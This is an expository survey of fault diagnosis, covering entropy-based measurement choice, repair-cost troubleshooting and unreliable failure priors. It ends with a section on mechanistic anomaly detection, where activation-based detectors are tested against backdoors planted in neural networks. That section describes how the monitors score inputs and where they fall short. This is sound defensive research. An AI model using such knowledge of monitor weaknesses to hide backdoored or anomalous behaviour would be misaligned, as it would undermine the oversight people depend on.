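The guarantee for the total number of measurements is weaker. With n equally likely candidates and yes/no tests, one-step choice takes on average at most ln n + 1 times as many measurements as the best plan. For 1,000 candidates, this factor is 7.9. When the candidates have different probabilities, the factor grows with ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the least likely one. In the five-component circuit, the candidate in which everything is broken has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so ln(1/p) is 23, although only three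 internal quantities can be measured. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to predict how well one-step choice will do on a particular device. It mainly rules out losses that grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) extended the guarantee to problems in which only groups of candidates matter. Their edge-cutting rule works as follows:

1. Draw a line between every two candidates that belong to different groups, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
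2. When a reading eliminates a candidate, cut all the lines attached to it.
3. Choose the measurement with the highest expected weight of cut lines per unit of cost.
4. Stop when no lines are left, because all remaining candidates then belong to the same group.

In the example with two boards, the groups are {00, 11} and {01, 10}, with four lines of equal weight between them. Reading one board leaves one candidate in each group, so it cuts three lines whatever the result. The test for 00 cuts all four lines if it passes and two if it fails, which averages 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The rule therefore selects reading one board and then the other, which takes 2 measurements and is optimal. It works because it counts the elimination of candidates that would have to be eliminated eventually, even if the probability of a match hasn't changed yet.

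The same rule can handle noisy tests, where the true fault does not fully determine the result. Each hypothesis is then a complete list of the results that all the tests would give, and lists that would lead to the same final decision form a group. This requires a correct probability for every list and advance knowledge of every test's cost. It also assumes that repeating a test gives the same result, so repetition cannot average out errors. The number of lists can be enormous. Three unread quantities with 16 possible values each already produce 4,096 lists.

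The 2010 paper stated that the expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Its proof relied on a general theorem by Golovin and Krause. Nan and Saligrama found a gap in the proof of that theorem in 2017, and Golovin and Krause replaced the theorem with a weaker version. In 2021, Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni proved that the factor grows only logarithmically, so the original guarantee holds apart from its exact constant.

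If a test's errors vary from one repetition to the next, a technician may want to repeat it, so a plan must allow for repeats. Pattipati and colleagues treat this case as a partially observed Markov decision problem, in which each action depends on the current probabilities of all the faults. Because those probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, solving the problem exactly takes a great deal of computation. Pattipati and colleagues did so only on small problems, to check faster approximations.

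### When measurements and repairs cost money

Reading a voltage at an exposed connector may take seconds, while reaching a wire inside a sealed unit may take hours. The simplest way to account for this is to divide each measurement's expected gain by its cost. Rodler and colleagues instead find the best achievable value of a criterion such as information gain, then choose the cheapest measurement that attains it. In their main application, finding errors in collections of logical statements, many questions divide the candidates in the same way, so the program can choose the cheapest of these without losing information. However, this method never chooses a measurement that is slightly less informative but much cheaper.

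In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995), David Heckerman, John Breese and Koos Rommelse changed the goal from identifying the fault to fixing the device. Someone with a broken device usually wants it to work again, and knowing the exact fault is useful only if it makes the repair cheaper. They looked for the sequence of measurements and repairs with the lowest expected total cost.

Suppose exactly one component is faulty and the only available actions are repairs. Repairing component i costs Cᵢ and fixes the device with probability pᵢ. Repairing component 1 and then, if necessary, component 2 has an expected cost of C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂. The reverse order has an expected cost of C₂ + (1 − p₂)C₁. The first order is cheaper if p₁/C₁ is greater than p₂/C₂.

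Kalagnanam and Henrion proved that the same rule gives the best order for any number of components. The rule is to repair components in descending order of probability divided by cost. Pill and de Kleer's replacement order in the previous section is the special case where all costs are equal. When costs differ, it is not always best to start with the component most likely to be faulty. If component 1 is faulty with probability 0.6 and costs $90 to replace, and component 2 is faulty with probability 0.4 and costs $30, starting with component 2 costs $84 on average and starting with component 1 costs $102.

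*Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty*, the 1994 report the article builds on, lists three conditions for this result. Exactly one component must be faulty, the cost of each repair must not depend on the others, and the technician must make no observations between repairs except to check whether the device works. When these conditions don't hold, the method uses the ratios as an approximation and recalculates them after each step. It also lets the technician call for service, which guarantees a working device at a fixed price.

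An observation has value only if it can change the repairs. For each possible observation, the program calculates

expected cost = cost of the observation + Σ P(result) × expected repair cost after that result

If this cost is lower than the expected repair cost without the observation, the observation is worth making. The program chooses the observation with the lowest expected cost, then repeats the calculation. Like GDE, it looks only one step ahead, because it assumes no further observations of this kind will follow. The full decision tree would be too large even for modest devices. Heckerman and his co-workers calculate that 5 components and 3 observations produce a tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints.

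A repair can also make earlier readings obsolete. After a technician replaces a battery, for example, an earlier observation that the lights were dim may no longer hold. So the program discards any readings that the repair might have changed. GDE doesn't have to do this because it assumes that nothing changes during diagnosis.

### A case where entropy and repair costs disagree

The 1995 article illustrates its decision tree with a two-component device. An observation costs 5, repairing the first component costs 10, and repairing the second costs 20. Suppose also that exactly one component is faulty, that the first is faulty with probability 0.6, and that the observation shows with certainty which one is faulty.

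The observation gains 0.97 bits, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes/no result. By the minimum entropy rule, it is an excellent measurement. Its effect on cost is as follows:

- Repairing the first component immediately, and the second only if necessary, costs 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18.
- Observing first and then repairing the faulty component costs 5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 19.

Repairing the first component without observing anything is cheaper. The observation can only prevent an unnecessary repair of that component, which would cost 10 and happen with probability 0.4, so the observation is worth 4, less than its price.

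The two criteria can also select different measurements. Suppose the first component has two fault modes with a probability of 0.4 each, and the second is faulty with probability 0.2. A test that distinguishes one of the first component's fault modes from everything else gains 0.97 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a test that shows which component is faulty. Minimum entropy selects the fault-mode test, but that test's result never changes the order of repairs, so it saves nothing. The component test reduces the expected repair cost from 14 to 12. Sherlock could correct this second case by grouping the two fault modes, but grouping would not help in the first case, where each candidate already requires a different repair.

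Heckerman and his co-workers tested their program on 1,000 simulated cars that would not start. The table shows the average cost of getting the car to start.

| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Random repairs | $457 |
| Repairs in a fixed order, based mainly on inspection cost | $298 |
| Troubleshooting program | $154 |
| Repairs with perfect knowledge of the faults | $127 |

The last row is a lower limit for any method, so the program's average was at most 21% above that of the best possible plan. This is a stronger result than the comparison with random repairs or a fixed order, since neither of those methods uses observations. However, the cars were simulated with the same probabilities the program used, so the experiment doesn't show how the program would perform with inaccurate ones. The experiment also didn't include a version that chose observations by entropy, so it doesn't show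 how much the program gained by considering repair costs.

The troubleshooting method needs more information than GDE does, including the cost of every repair and observation. Minimum entropy may well be good enough when the faulty part is known to be cheap to replace, or when a technician has to report exactly what failed.

### Computing costs time too

GDE does not account for computation time, but a technician may have to wait for the program to recommend a measurement. Rodler includes this wait in the cost of a diagnosis session. If a measurement takes ten seconds and calculating the best one takes a minute, taking several mediocre measurements may be quicker than calculating and taking the best one.

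*Trading Off the Costs of Inference vs. Probing in Diagnosis* (De Kleer and Raiman, 1995) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly decides whether to compute further or take a measurement, depending on which has the better expected return. The user supplies the relative cost of computing and measuring. De Kleer and Raiman doubted that anyone would find a simple general formula for these returns, so they estimated them from experience with earlier diagnoses.

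When measurements are expensive, the algorithm behaves exactly like GDE or Sherlock. When computation is expensive, its reported total costs are far lower, and it is also said to avoid the rare cases in which computation would otherwise become unmanageable. On average, it never does worse than the older programs. These savings depend on the price of computation, which has fallen enormously since 1995, while the time needed to open a device and attach a meter has changed much less.

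### Testing computer networks

Tests in a computer network take little effort to run, but each one adds traffic, and somebody must collect and analyze the results. In *Adaptive Diagnosis in Distributed Systems*, Rish, Brodie and colleagues (2005) used information gain to reduce the number of tests. A test might send a short signal to a server to see whether it answers, or open a web page that needs a web server, an application server and a database. It fails if any component it depends on is faulty and succeeds otherwise.

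In the simplest version, at most one of the n components is faulty, and each is equally likely to be. If p is the probability that there is a fault, a test of k components fails with probability kp/n. Which component is faulty, if any, determines the result, so the test's information gain is the entropy of the result, which is highest when kp/n is one half. If p is 0.2 and there are 50 components, a test of all 50 gains 0.72 bits and a test of 25 gains 0.47. Once a fault has been detected, p is 1 and a test of 25 components is best. The chain of four inverters followed the same pattern, with the output measured first and the midpoint second.

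Network managers usually run a fixed set of tests every few minutes. The set has to be able to identify any possible fault, and Rish and her co-workers prove that choosing the smallest such set is also NP-hard. Rish, Brodie and Ma had earlier used a fast approximation to reduce the size of a fixed set by almost half (*Efficient fault diagnosis using probing*, 2002). The adaptive method saves more tests because it runs only those that are useful given the results so far.

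One real network in the 2005 study had 34 components and 29 tests chosen by an expert. The smallest fixed set that could identify any single fault contained 24 tests. The adaptive method needed 7.5 tests on average, 69% fewer than the fixed set, and never more than 16. The average reduction was between 60% and 75% in most of the real networks and over 60% in larger simulated networks.

These figures show the benefit of choosing each test in light of earlier results, but not how close the method comes to the best adaptive plan. Identifying one of 34 equally likely faults with yes/no tests takes at least log₂ 34 ≈ 5.1 tests on average. The best plan for this network therefore averages between 5.1 and 7.5 tests, possibly well above 5.1 because the available tests allow only some ways of dividing the suspects.

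The calculation is easy here because there is at most one fault. If any combination of components can fail, even the information gain of a single test becomes hard to calculate. Real networks also lose messages, so a test can fail when every component works. They may also send a message around a broken component, so a test can succeed when it should fail.

Components may also fail or recover during diagnosis. If a test failed two minutes ago and succeeds now, a component could have been repaired, or one of the results could be wrong. To handle this, Rish and her co-workers add the probabilities of failure and repair over time to the model. They also propose a faster approximation, which assumes that changes happen one at a time and slowly enough for the program to process each before the next.

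## When the failure probabilities are missing or wrong

Ranking candidates and choosing measurements by entropy both require a failure probability for each component. The manufacturer of a common part may have a reliable figure, but an engineer may have to guess for a new device or a recently written knowledge base. Choosing a good measurement often requires only a rough idea of which faults are most likely, while deciding when to stop measuring requires a fairly accurate idea of how likely they are.

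### Where the numbers come from

Repair records are the obvious source of failure probabilities, but an engineer has to decide which records to use. Butcher and Sheppard (2009), in *Distributional Smoothing in Bayesian Fault Diagnosis*, discuss this problem for a fleet of helicopters. Pooling the whole fleet's records gives the most data, but the helicopters may come from different production runs, fly in different conditions or carry different replacement parts, so the average may be wrong for every one of them. A single helicopter's records describe it better, but there are too few for errors to average out. In Butcher and Sheppard's earlier experiments, neither choice was always more accurate.

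Their compromise is a weighted estimate:

estimate = (k + m × f) / (n + m)

Butcher and Sheppard estimate the probability that a test gives a certain result when a certain part is faulty as (k + m × f) / (n + m), where n is the number of times this helicopter has had the fault, k is how many of those times the test gave that result, f is the rate of that result for the same fault across the whole fleet, and m sets how much weight the fleet rate gets. For example, if a test caught a faulty gyroscope 4 times out of 4 on one helicopter but catches 70% across the fleet, then m = 4 gives (4 + 4 × 0.7) / 8 = 0.85. Butcher and Sheppard did not adjust the parts' failure rates toward the fleet's in this way, because their earlier results had depended strongly on using each machine's own rates. They expected that combining machine and fleet data would work better than using either alone, and simulations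 of 25 different machines largely confirmed this.

Nobody keeps repair records for the statements in a knowledge base, so *Interactive ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2011) estimates their failure probabilities from typical human mistakes. An ontology is a set of logical statements that define the terms of a subject and how they relate. People who write ontologies often confuse "all" with "some", so a statement containing these words is more likely to be wrong. The user assigns an error probability to each type of logical operator, or the program estimates it from earlier debugging sessions. A statement is faulty if at least one of its operators is. A statement with two uses of "some" at 0.05 each, a negation at 0.01 and two other operators at 0.001 each has a failure probability of 1 − 0.95² × 0.99 × 0.999² = 0.108.

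A user with no information can give every operator the same small failure probability. Statements will still have different failure probabilities, because longer ones contain more operators.

### Counting candidates instead of weighing them

*Using Crude Probability Estimates to Guide Diagnosis* (de Kleer, 1990) shows that, for circuits, assuming equal small failure probabilities can be enough to choose measurements. Suppose all components fail independently with the same very small probability p. By the product formula, each additional fault multiplies a candidate's probability by p/(1 − p), which is close to zero. The candidates with the fewest faults therefore share nearly all the probability equally, and the exact value of p no longer matters.

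Let N be the number of these candidates, and let c be the number of them that predict a particular value v. If every candidate predicts some value, the probability of reading v is c/N. Substituting this into GDE's formula for the expected entropy gives

Hₑ = (1/N) Σ c ln c

where the sum runs over the predicted values. N is the same for every quantity, so the best measurement is the one with the smallest Σ c ln c.

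In the five-component circuit, three single-fault candidates remain after F = 10. They predict the following values:

| Quantity | [A1] | [M1] | [M2] | Σ c ln c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| X | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 ln 3 = 3.30 |

On GDE's cost scale, these sums correspond to 0.36 for G, X and Y and 1 for Z. The full calculation with p = 0.01 gave 0.28 for G, 0.34 for X and Y, and 0.95 for Z. The rankings differ only in that counting ties G with X and Y, while the full calculation puts G slightly ahead, mostly because of double faults. After G = 12, [A1] and [M1] remain, and counting and GDE both select X.

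For a quantity with two possible values, Σ c ln c is smallest when the candidates divide evenly between them, so in this case de Kleer's method amounts to applying the split-in-half rule only to the candidates with the fewest faults. In the circuit, applying the rule to all four minimal candidates would mean measuring Y instead of X.

Counting faults can't be used to choose the next measurement once a single candidate has the fewest faults. Sherlock has the same limitation when it keeps only one leading diagnosis. After X is measured as 6, the single candidate is [A1]. If a technician measures Y anyway and gets 4, counting can resume with the two double faults, [A2, M2] and [M2, M3].

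The shortcut also requires p to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of components. In the earlier example of 1,000 components with p = 0.01, the double faults that extend a given single fault are together about ten times as probable as that fault alone.

When failure rates are unequal, ranking diagnoses by their number of faults can exclude the correct one. One of Shchekotykhin and colleagues' examples is a five-statement ontology whose conflicts have the same pattern as the circuit's, so it also has two single-fault and two double-fault minimal candidates. The true diagnosis is a double fault, in statements with failure probabilities of 0.107 and 0.051. It is about half as probable as one of the single faults and more than three times as probable as the other, but counting faults would leave only the two single faults under consideration.

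Counting still requires a list of candidates. Siddiqi and Huang point out that this list can be exponentially long even if it includes only the diagnoses with the fewest faults.

### Two components on one power supply

The ranking can be badly wrong even when every component's failure rate is exactly right, because the product formula assumes that components fail independently. Suppose A2 and M2 share a power supply that fails with probability 0.005 and makes both faulty when it does. Each also fails on its own with probability 0.005. In the repair records, each would be faulty about 1% of the time, as in the worked example.

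The product formula puts the probability that both are faulty at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The true probability is about 0.005, because a single failure of the supply is enough to cause both faults. The formula therefore ranks the double fault using a probability that is 50 times too low.

This would change the diagnosis after X = 6. With the shortcut likelihoods used in the earlier tables, [A1] had a probability of 0.942 and [A2, M2] less than 0.01. Accounting for the shared supply changes these to 0.64 and 0.32. A program with a stopping threshold of 0.9 would then continue measuring, and reading Y would have an expected gain of about 0.65 nats instead of 0.10. With the full 1/m rule, the odds of [A1] over [A2, M2] would fall from 1,584:1 to about 32:1, so the program would still stop too early.

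An engineer who knows about the supply can add it to the model as a sixth component, which requires one more failure probability. Unknown common causes are much harder to handle. A device with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that might fail together, and no repair shop sees enough failures to estimate a probability for each.

Knowledge bases probably have the same problem, since someone who confuses "all" with "some" in one statement is likely to do it again. In the five-statement example, both faults are roughly this kind of mistake, yet the program multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent.

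### Entropy against split-in-half

Split-in-half ignores probabilities, so wrong ones don't affect which measurement it chooses. Shchekotykhin and colleagues compared it with entropy on seven real ontologies, with 44 to 2,579 statements each, to find out when it is the better choice. As in Rodler's sampling experiments, each measurement is a question to an expert.

They generated error probabilities for the logical operators from three distributions. The extreme one assigned nearly all the probability to a few operators, the moderate one favored some operators slightly, and the uniform one gave every operator the same probability. They then ranked the minimal diagnoses by prior probability and divided them into three groups, each with roughly a third of the total probability. They drew the true diagnosis from the most probable group in the "good" case, the middle group in the "average" case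 and the least probable group in the "bad" case. They ran 30 sessions for each combination of distribution and case.

The table gives the average number of questions with the extreme distribution, for entropy first and split-in-half second.

| Ontology | Minimal diagnoses | Good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 6 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 3.0 / 2.6 |
| Koala | 10 | 1.7 / 3.3 | 1.8 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
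| Sweet-JPL | 13 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 3.5 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| miniTambis | 48 | 2.4 / 5.3 | 2.5 / 5.1 | 6.4 / 5.9 |
| University | 90 | 2.7 / 5.9 | 3.4 / 5.9 | 9.1 / 7.0 |
| Economy | 864 | 3.2 / 7.9 | 4.6 / 8.0 | 12.3 / 11.5 |
| Transportation | 1,782 | 5.6 / 8.0 | 6.9 / 9.0 | 12.4 / 12.7 |

Across the three distributions, entropy needed fewer questions in all 21 good cases, 18 of the 21 average cases and 4 of the 21 bad ones. The reduction in the good cases was often large, up to 60%. When entropy needed more questions in the bad cases, the difference was usually smaller, although it reached three questions for University with the uniform distribution.

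The "bad" case can occur even when the prior is accurate. The three groups hold about equal probability, so the true diagnosis would fall in the last group about a third of the time. Averaging the three cases therefore roughly estimates how entropy performs with an accurate prior. For University with the extreme distribution, entropy averages 5.1 questions and split-in-half averages 6.3. With the uniform distribution, entropy averages 7.2 and split-in-half 6.6, so weak information may not be worth using there.

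Some of entropy's advantage comes from stopping earlier rather than asking better questions. Sessions using entropy ended once the probability of the leading diagnosis was 0.85 higher than that of the next. Split-in-half has no probabilities, so it could not use this rule and continued until one diagnosis was left or no question could separate the rest. The table shows the number of questions but not how often stopping early led to a wrong diagnosis.

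### A rule that adjusts its caution

Suppose a program has ten leading diagnoses and assigns one of them a probability of one half. The entropy rule will choose a measurement that separates this diagnosis from the other nine. If the probability is correct, the result identifies the fault half the time. If it is too high, the result usually eliminates only that one diagnosis and leaves nine, whereas split-in-half always eliminates five.

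*RIO* (2013) presents a rule that moves between split-in-half and entropy, called risk optimization in the earlier comparison of samples. The rule requires every question to eliminate at least a certain number of the leading diagnoses, whichever answer comes back. Among the questions that do, it picks one with high information gain. The required number changes during the session depending on how many diagnoses the answers have eliminated so far. The rule behaves like split-in-half when this number is close to half of the leading diagnoses, and like entropy when it is low.

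*A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) describes the adjustable setting as the current amount of trust in the probabilities. The user can also limit how cautious or bold the rule becomes, according to *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging*.

### Eight rules compared

In *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis*, Patrick Rodler and Wolfgang Schmid tested a slightly modified version of this rule, along with entropy, split-in-half, four newer rules and random choice. They used four of the same ontologies: miniTambis, University, Economy and Transportation. They varied how unequal the error probabilities were, how they assigned those probabilities to operators, and whether the program considered 6, 10 or 14 leading diagnoses. Running 20 sessions per combination gave up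 to 51,840 sessions, minus some duplicates that they discarded.

They simulated good and bad priors by varying how the expert answered. If the program expected a "yes" with probability x, a "plausible" expert said yes with probability x, a "random" expert with probability one half, and an "implausible" expert with probability 1 − x. The next table shows how many more questions the worst rule needed than the best one with ten leading diagnoses, as a range over the four ontologies.

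| Expert's answers | Equal error probabilities | Moderately unequal | Very unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 59–64% | 93–176% | 90–174% |
| Random | 30–46% | 33–50% | 37–53% |
| Implausible | 67–121% | 102–191% | 93–277% |

In the most extreme case, the wrong rule needed nearly four times as many questions as the right one. No rule was best in all 36 combinations in the table. Entropy came within 3% of the best result in seven, including five of the 12 with plausible answers but none of the 12 with implausible ones. The authors conclude that entropy, despite its popularity, did well only in the plausible scenarios. Even there, a rule that favors questions whose likelier answer eliminates many diagnoses was near the best result more often, in seven of the 12.

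Split-in-half was never within 3% of the best, but the quality of the probabilities hardly affected it. The modified risk rule mostly performed between entropy and split-in-half. Considering more leading diagnoses made little difference on average, though it increased both the benefit of good probabilities and the damage from bad ones.

When the answers were implausible, choosing questions at random was best or nearly best in eight of the 12 combinations. Rodler and Schmid suggest this is because wrong probabilities cannot affect a random choice. That doesn't explain why random choice also beat split-in-half, which ignores probabilities too.

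The way the answers were simulated may explain this result. An implausible expert tends to give the answer the program considers unlikely, which tends to eliminate the larger group of diagnoses. Questions that split the diagnoses unevenly therefore eliminate more than half of them on average, and random selection often picks such questions.

The random expert makes questions that should rarely get a "yes" look even better. If one of ten equally likely diagnoses is true, a question that singles out one of them should get a "yes" one time in ten. The random expert says yes half the time, and each "yes" eliminates the other nine diagnoses. The "most probable singleton" rule asks this kind of question and was among the best in all 12 combinations with random answers. It would probably do less well with a real fault, which stays the same from one question to the next. This objection applies less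 to the plausible scenario, because its answers follow the program's own probabilities.

### What further measurements can correct

With enough measurements, GDE can largely correct for rough priors, because a reading that contradicts a candidate eliminates it however probable it was, as Y = 4 did with [A1]. If a technician measures every quantity, the surviving candidates are the same for any nonzero failure probabilities, and the priors affect only how those candidates rank. For example, [A2, M2] ended at 0.970 with p = 0.01, but with p = 0.1 it would have ended at 0.9³ = 0.73.

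A zero prior is an exception, because Bayes' rule can never raise it. An engineer who enters zero for a part because the records show no failures permanently rules out that part. A smoothed estimate like the one for the helicopters avoids this, as long as the fleet rate itself isn't zero.

In theory, a moderately wrong prior adds only a few questions. With ideal yes/no questions, isolating a candidate takes about log₂(1/p) of them, where p is the probability the program assigns to it. If the true fault should have a probability of 1/4 but the program assigns it 1/64, isolating it takes about six questions instead of two. An error by a factor of 16 therefore adds four questions, and doubling the error adds one more.

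Shchekotykhin and colleagues make the stronger claim that entropy is preferable even with a bad prior once a session takes more than ten questions, because the answers gradually correct the probabilities. Their table only partly supports this. In the bad cases, Economy and Transportation both needed more than ten questions on average, and entropy was slightly better for Transportation but slightly worse for Economy under all three distributions. For University in the bad case, the table lists 9.1 to 10.0 questions for entropy and 7.0 to 7.2 for split-in-half. They describe the two rules as about equal there, but the figures they cite, 7.27 and 7.37 questions, are from the table's average case.

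Later evidence can correct a prior only if someone collects it, and the stopping rule uses the same prior to decide whether to collect more. After X = 6 in the five-component circuit, the probability of [A1] depends on p as follows, again with the shortcut likelihoods:

| Failure probability of each component | Probability of [A1] after X = 6 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | 0.942 |
| 0.02 | 0.888 |
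| 0.1 | 0.560 |

The measurements up to this point could have been the same in every row, because X separates [A1] from [M1] whatever the common failure probability is. But with a threshold of 0.9, a program that assumes p = 0.01 stops and diagnoses A1, while one that assumes p = 0.02 goes on to measure Y and finds that M2 is faulty. Few engineers know a failure rate to within a factor of two. When replacing the wrong part would be expensive, it may be safer to repeat the calculation with several plausible failure rates and stop only if they all lead to the same decision.

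## Anomaly scores over activations compared with probabilities of diagnoses

GDE needs an engineer to list the components, their correct behavior and their failure rates, which nobody can do for a large neural network. Researchers in mechanistic anomaly detection therefore ask only whether the network produced a particular output in its usual way.

Paul Christiano set out the task in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. If the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view, it may be predicting that nobody will steal it, or that a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the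 same in both cases, so the output alone can't distinguish them.

Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output for the input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On a set of reference inputs, f varies around its average for reasons that count as normal. For a new input, the task is to work out how much of the difference between f(x) and that average comes from those same reasons. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, ARC's version looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, which may include ordinary-looking inputs and exclude strange ones.

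ARC proposed backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which inputs activate it, so they can count a detector's mistakes.

### A list of reasons

The simplest version of ARC's plan resembles a list of candidate diagnoses. The diamond can appear safe for N different reasons that never occur together, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the bad ones account for at most a small share, ε, of the reference inputs. A new input is suspicious if the reasons other than the one behind it together account for at least 1 − ε of the reference inputs.

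Suppose four reasons have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and ε is 0.02. The first three reasons cover 99% of cases, so an input that depends on the fourth is suspicious. Without the third reason, the other three would cover only 91%, so the third counts as normal.

This rule also flags harmless reasons that are rare, though ARC worries more about harmless reasons that are new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the reference cases, a clever defense against a thief could look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. GDE doesn't have this difficulty because each candidate diagnosis is a list of faults, whereas ARC's rule uses only rarity to identify bad reasons.

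The rule also requires a list of reasons, which nobody can yet produce for a real network. In ARC's 2026 overview of its research, Michael Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner" and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. Detectors often find planted backdoors from activations, so he goes too far when he says that there is no way to tell from a failing model's activations that something has gone wrong. But nobody has shown that detectors can find faults that arise by themselves in large models.

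### Distance from the trusted set

Working detectors don't use explanations. They record a network's activations on a trusted set of inputs, on which the network presumably behaves normally, and give each new input an anomaly score that increases with the distance between its activations and those of the trusted set. The trusted set must not include inputs that trigger the behavior the detector should find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts as its trusted set, assuming that a backdoor's triggers are too rare to appear among them.

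The most widely used score is the Mahalanobis distance. To calculate it, one first finds the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The distance d of a new set of activations x is then given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, a deviation increases d more if it lies in a direction in which the trusted activations rarely vary. For example, two activations that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, usually rise and fall together. At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each activation is only 2 standard deviations from its mean, but the first point has a distance of 2.1 and the second a distance of 8.9 because its activations have moved in opposite directions.

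If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, the logarithm of their probability density at x is

ln p(x) = −½ d² + constant

where the constant doesn't depend on x. Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is therefore the same as ranking them by how rare their activations would be under that Gaussian. In the example, the density at (2, 2) is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times that at (2, −2). This is a statement about normal inputs only. It gives no probability that the input is anomalous, and it depends on real activations being roughly Gaussian.

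Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. One layer of a medium-sized language model may have 4,096 activations, and Σ has an inverse only if there are more trusted examples than activations. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200 trusted examples. They calculate one distance per layer from the change in activations between consecutive layers, ignoring correlations within a layer. They then calculate a second Mahalanobis distance over these 28 to 48 layer scores, this time including correlations.

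The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, does not assume a Gaussian. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Find the k trusted examples whose activations are nearest to those of the new input.
2. Estimate how crowded the region around the new input is, as one divided by the average distance to these neighbors.
3. Do the same for each of the neighbors.
4. Divide the neighbors' average crowding by that of the new input.

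A result near 1 means the new input is about as crowded as its neighbors, and a much higher result means it is isolated. Suppose the trusted activations form a tight cluster with typical gaps of 0.1 and a loose one with gaps of 1. A new point at a distance of 1 from its neighbors would score about 10 next to the tight cluster but about 1 next to the loose one. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters could easily fail to distinguish these two cases.

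*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) uses an even simpler score. For each neuron, a unit that computes one activation, it finds the range that contains all but the lowest and highest 1% (or 0.1%) of the neuron's activations on clean data. A new input's score is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their ranges. With 1,000 neurons and 1% cut off at each end, a normal input should have about 20 neurons out of range on average.

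This count takes almost no extra time to calculate, but it ignores how neurons vary together. The point (2, −2) in the earlier example would score zero because both values lie between −2.33 and 2.33, the central 98% of a bell curve. In a real network, other neurons that combine the two values may reveal the problem. Correlations also make the count hard to interpret. If the neurons were independent, 40 out of 1,000 would be extremely rare for a normal input, but if many of them respond to the same feature, that count may be common.

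On 12 tabular datasets, the worst of three versions of RangeAD had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods. In a test with an image classifier, RangeAD scored 0.94 to 0.97 at distinguishing astronomy pictures and optical illusions from ordinary photographs, compared with 0.68 for the best competitor. Both tests involve unusual inputs rather than unusual processing, so they show that activation ranges carry information but are only indirect evidence for ARC's task.

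### Attribution to trusted examples

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not measure distances between activations. They change the network's weights slightly and observe which inputs respond alike. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, a change that makes the network worse at one should also make it worse at the other. The method has four steps:

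1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the network, favoring those that still perform well.
2. For each copy, calculate the loss, a measure of error, on every trusted example.
3. Calculate the loss on the new input too, treating the original network's own output as the correct answer.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example across the copies, and average the correlations.

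A low average means that the trusted examples don't account for the output, so the input is suspicious. For image classifiers, averaging within each class of trusted images and taking the highest class average worked better, since a normal picture of an airplane only needs to resemble other airplanes.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success geometrically. A backdoor that interfered with normal inputs would noticeably lower the network's accuracy on them. A successful backdoor must therefore depend mostly on directions in weight space that hardly affect normal inputs. Moving the weights in those directions changes the loss on triggered inputs but not on trusted ones, so the correlation is low.

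They tested the method on image classifiers using the defense effectiveness rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean inputs + 1) / 2

Any rise counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a defense that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by five percentage points scores 0.95. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best competing method. The two other versions also beat STRIP, at 0.890 and 0.910, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the best version afterward.

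The ratings are optimistic for both methods, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to give the highest rating. A user can't do that without knowing which inputs contain triggers. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. Some of that fall may not be due to worse detection, since no defense can get a high rating when the network has barely learned the backdoor. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time without a defense, the highest possible rating is 0.65.

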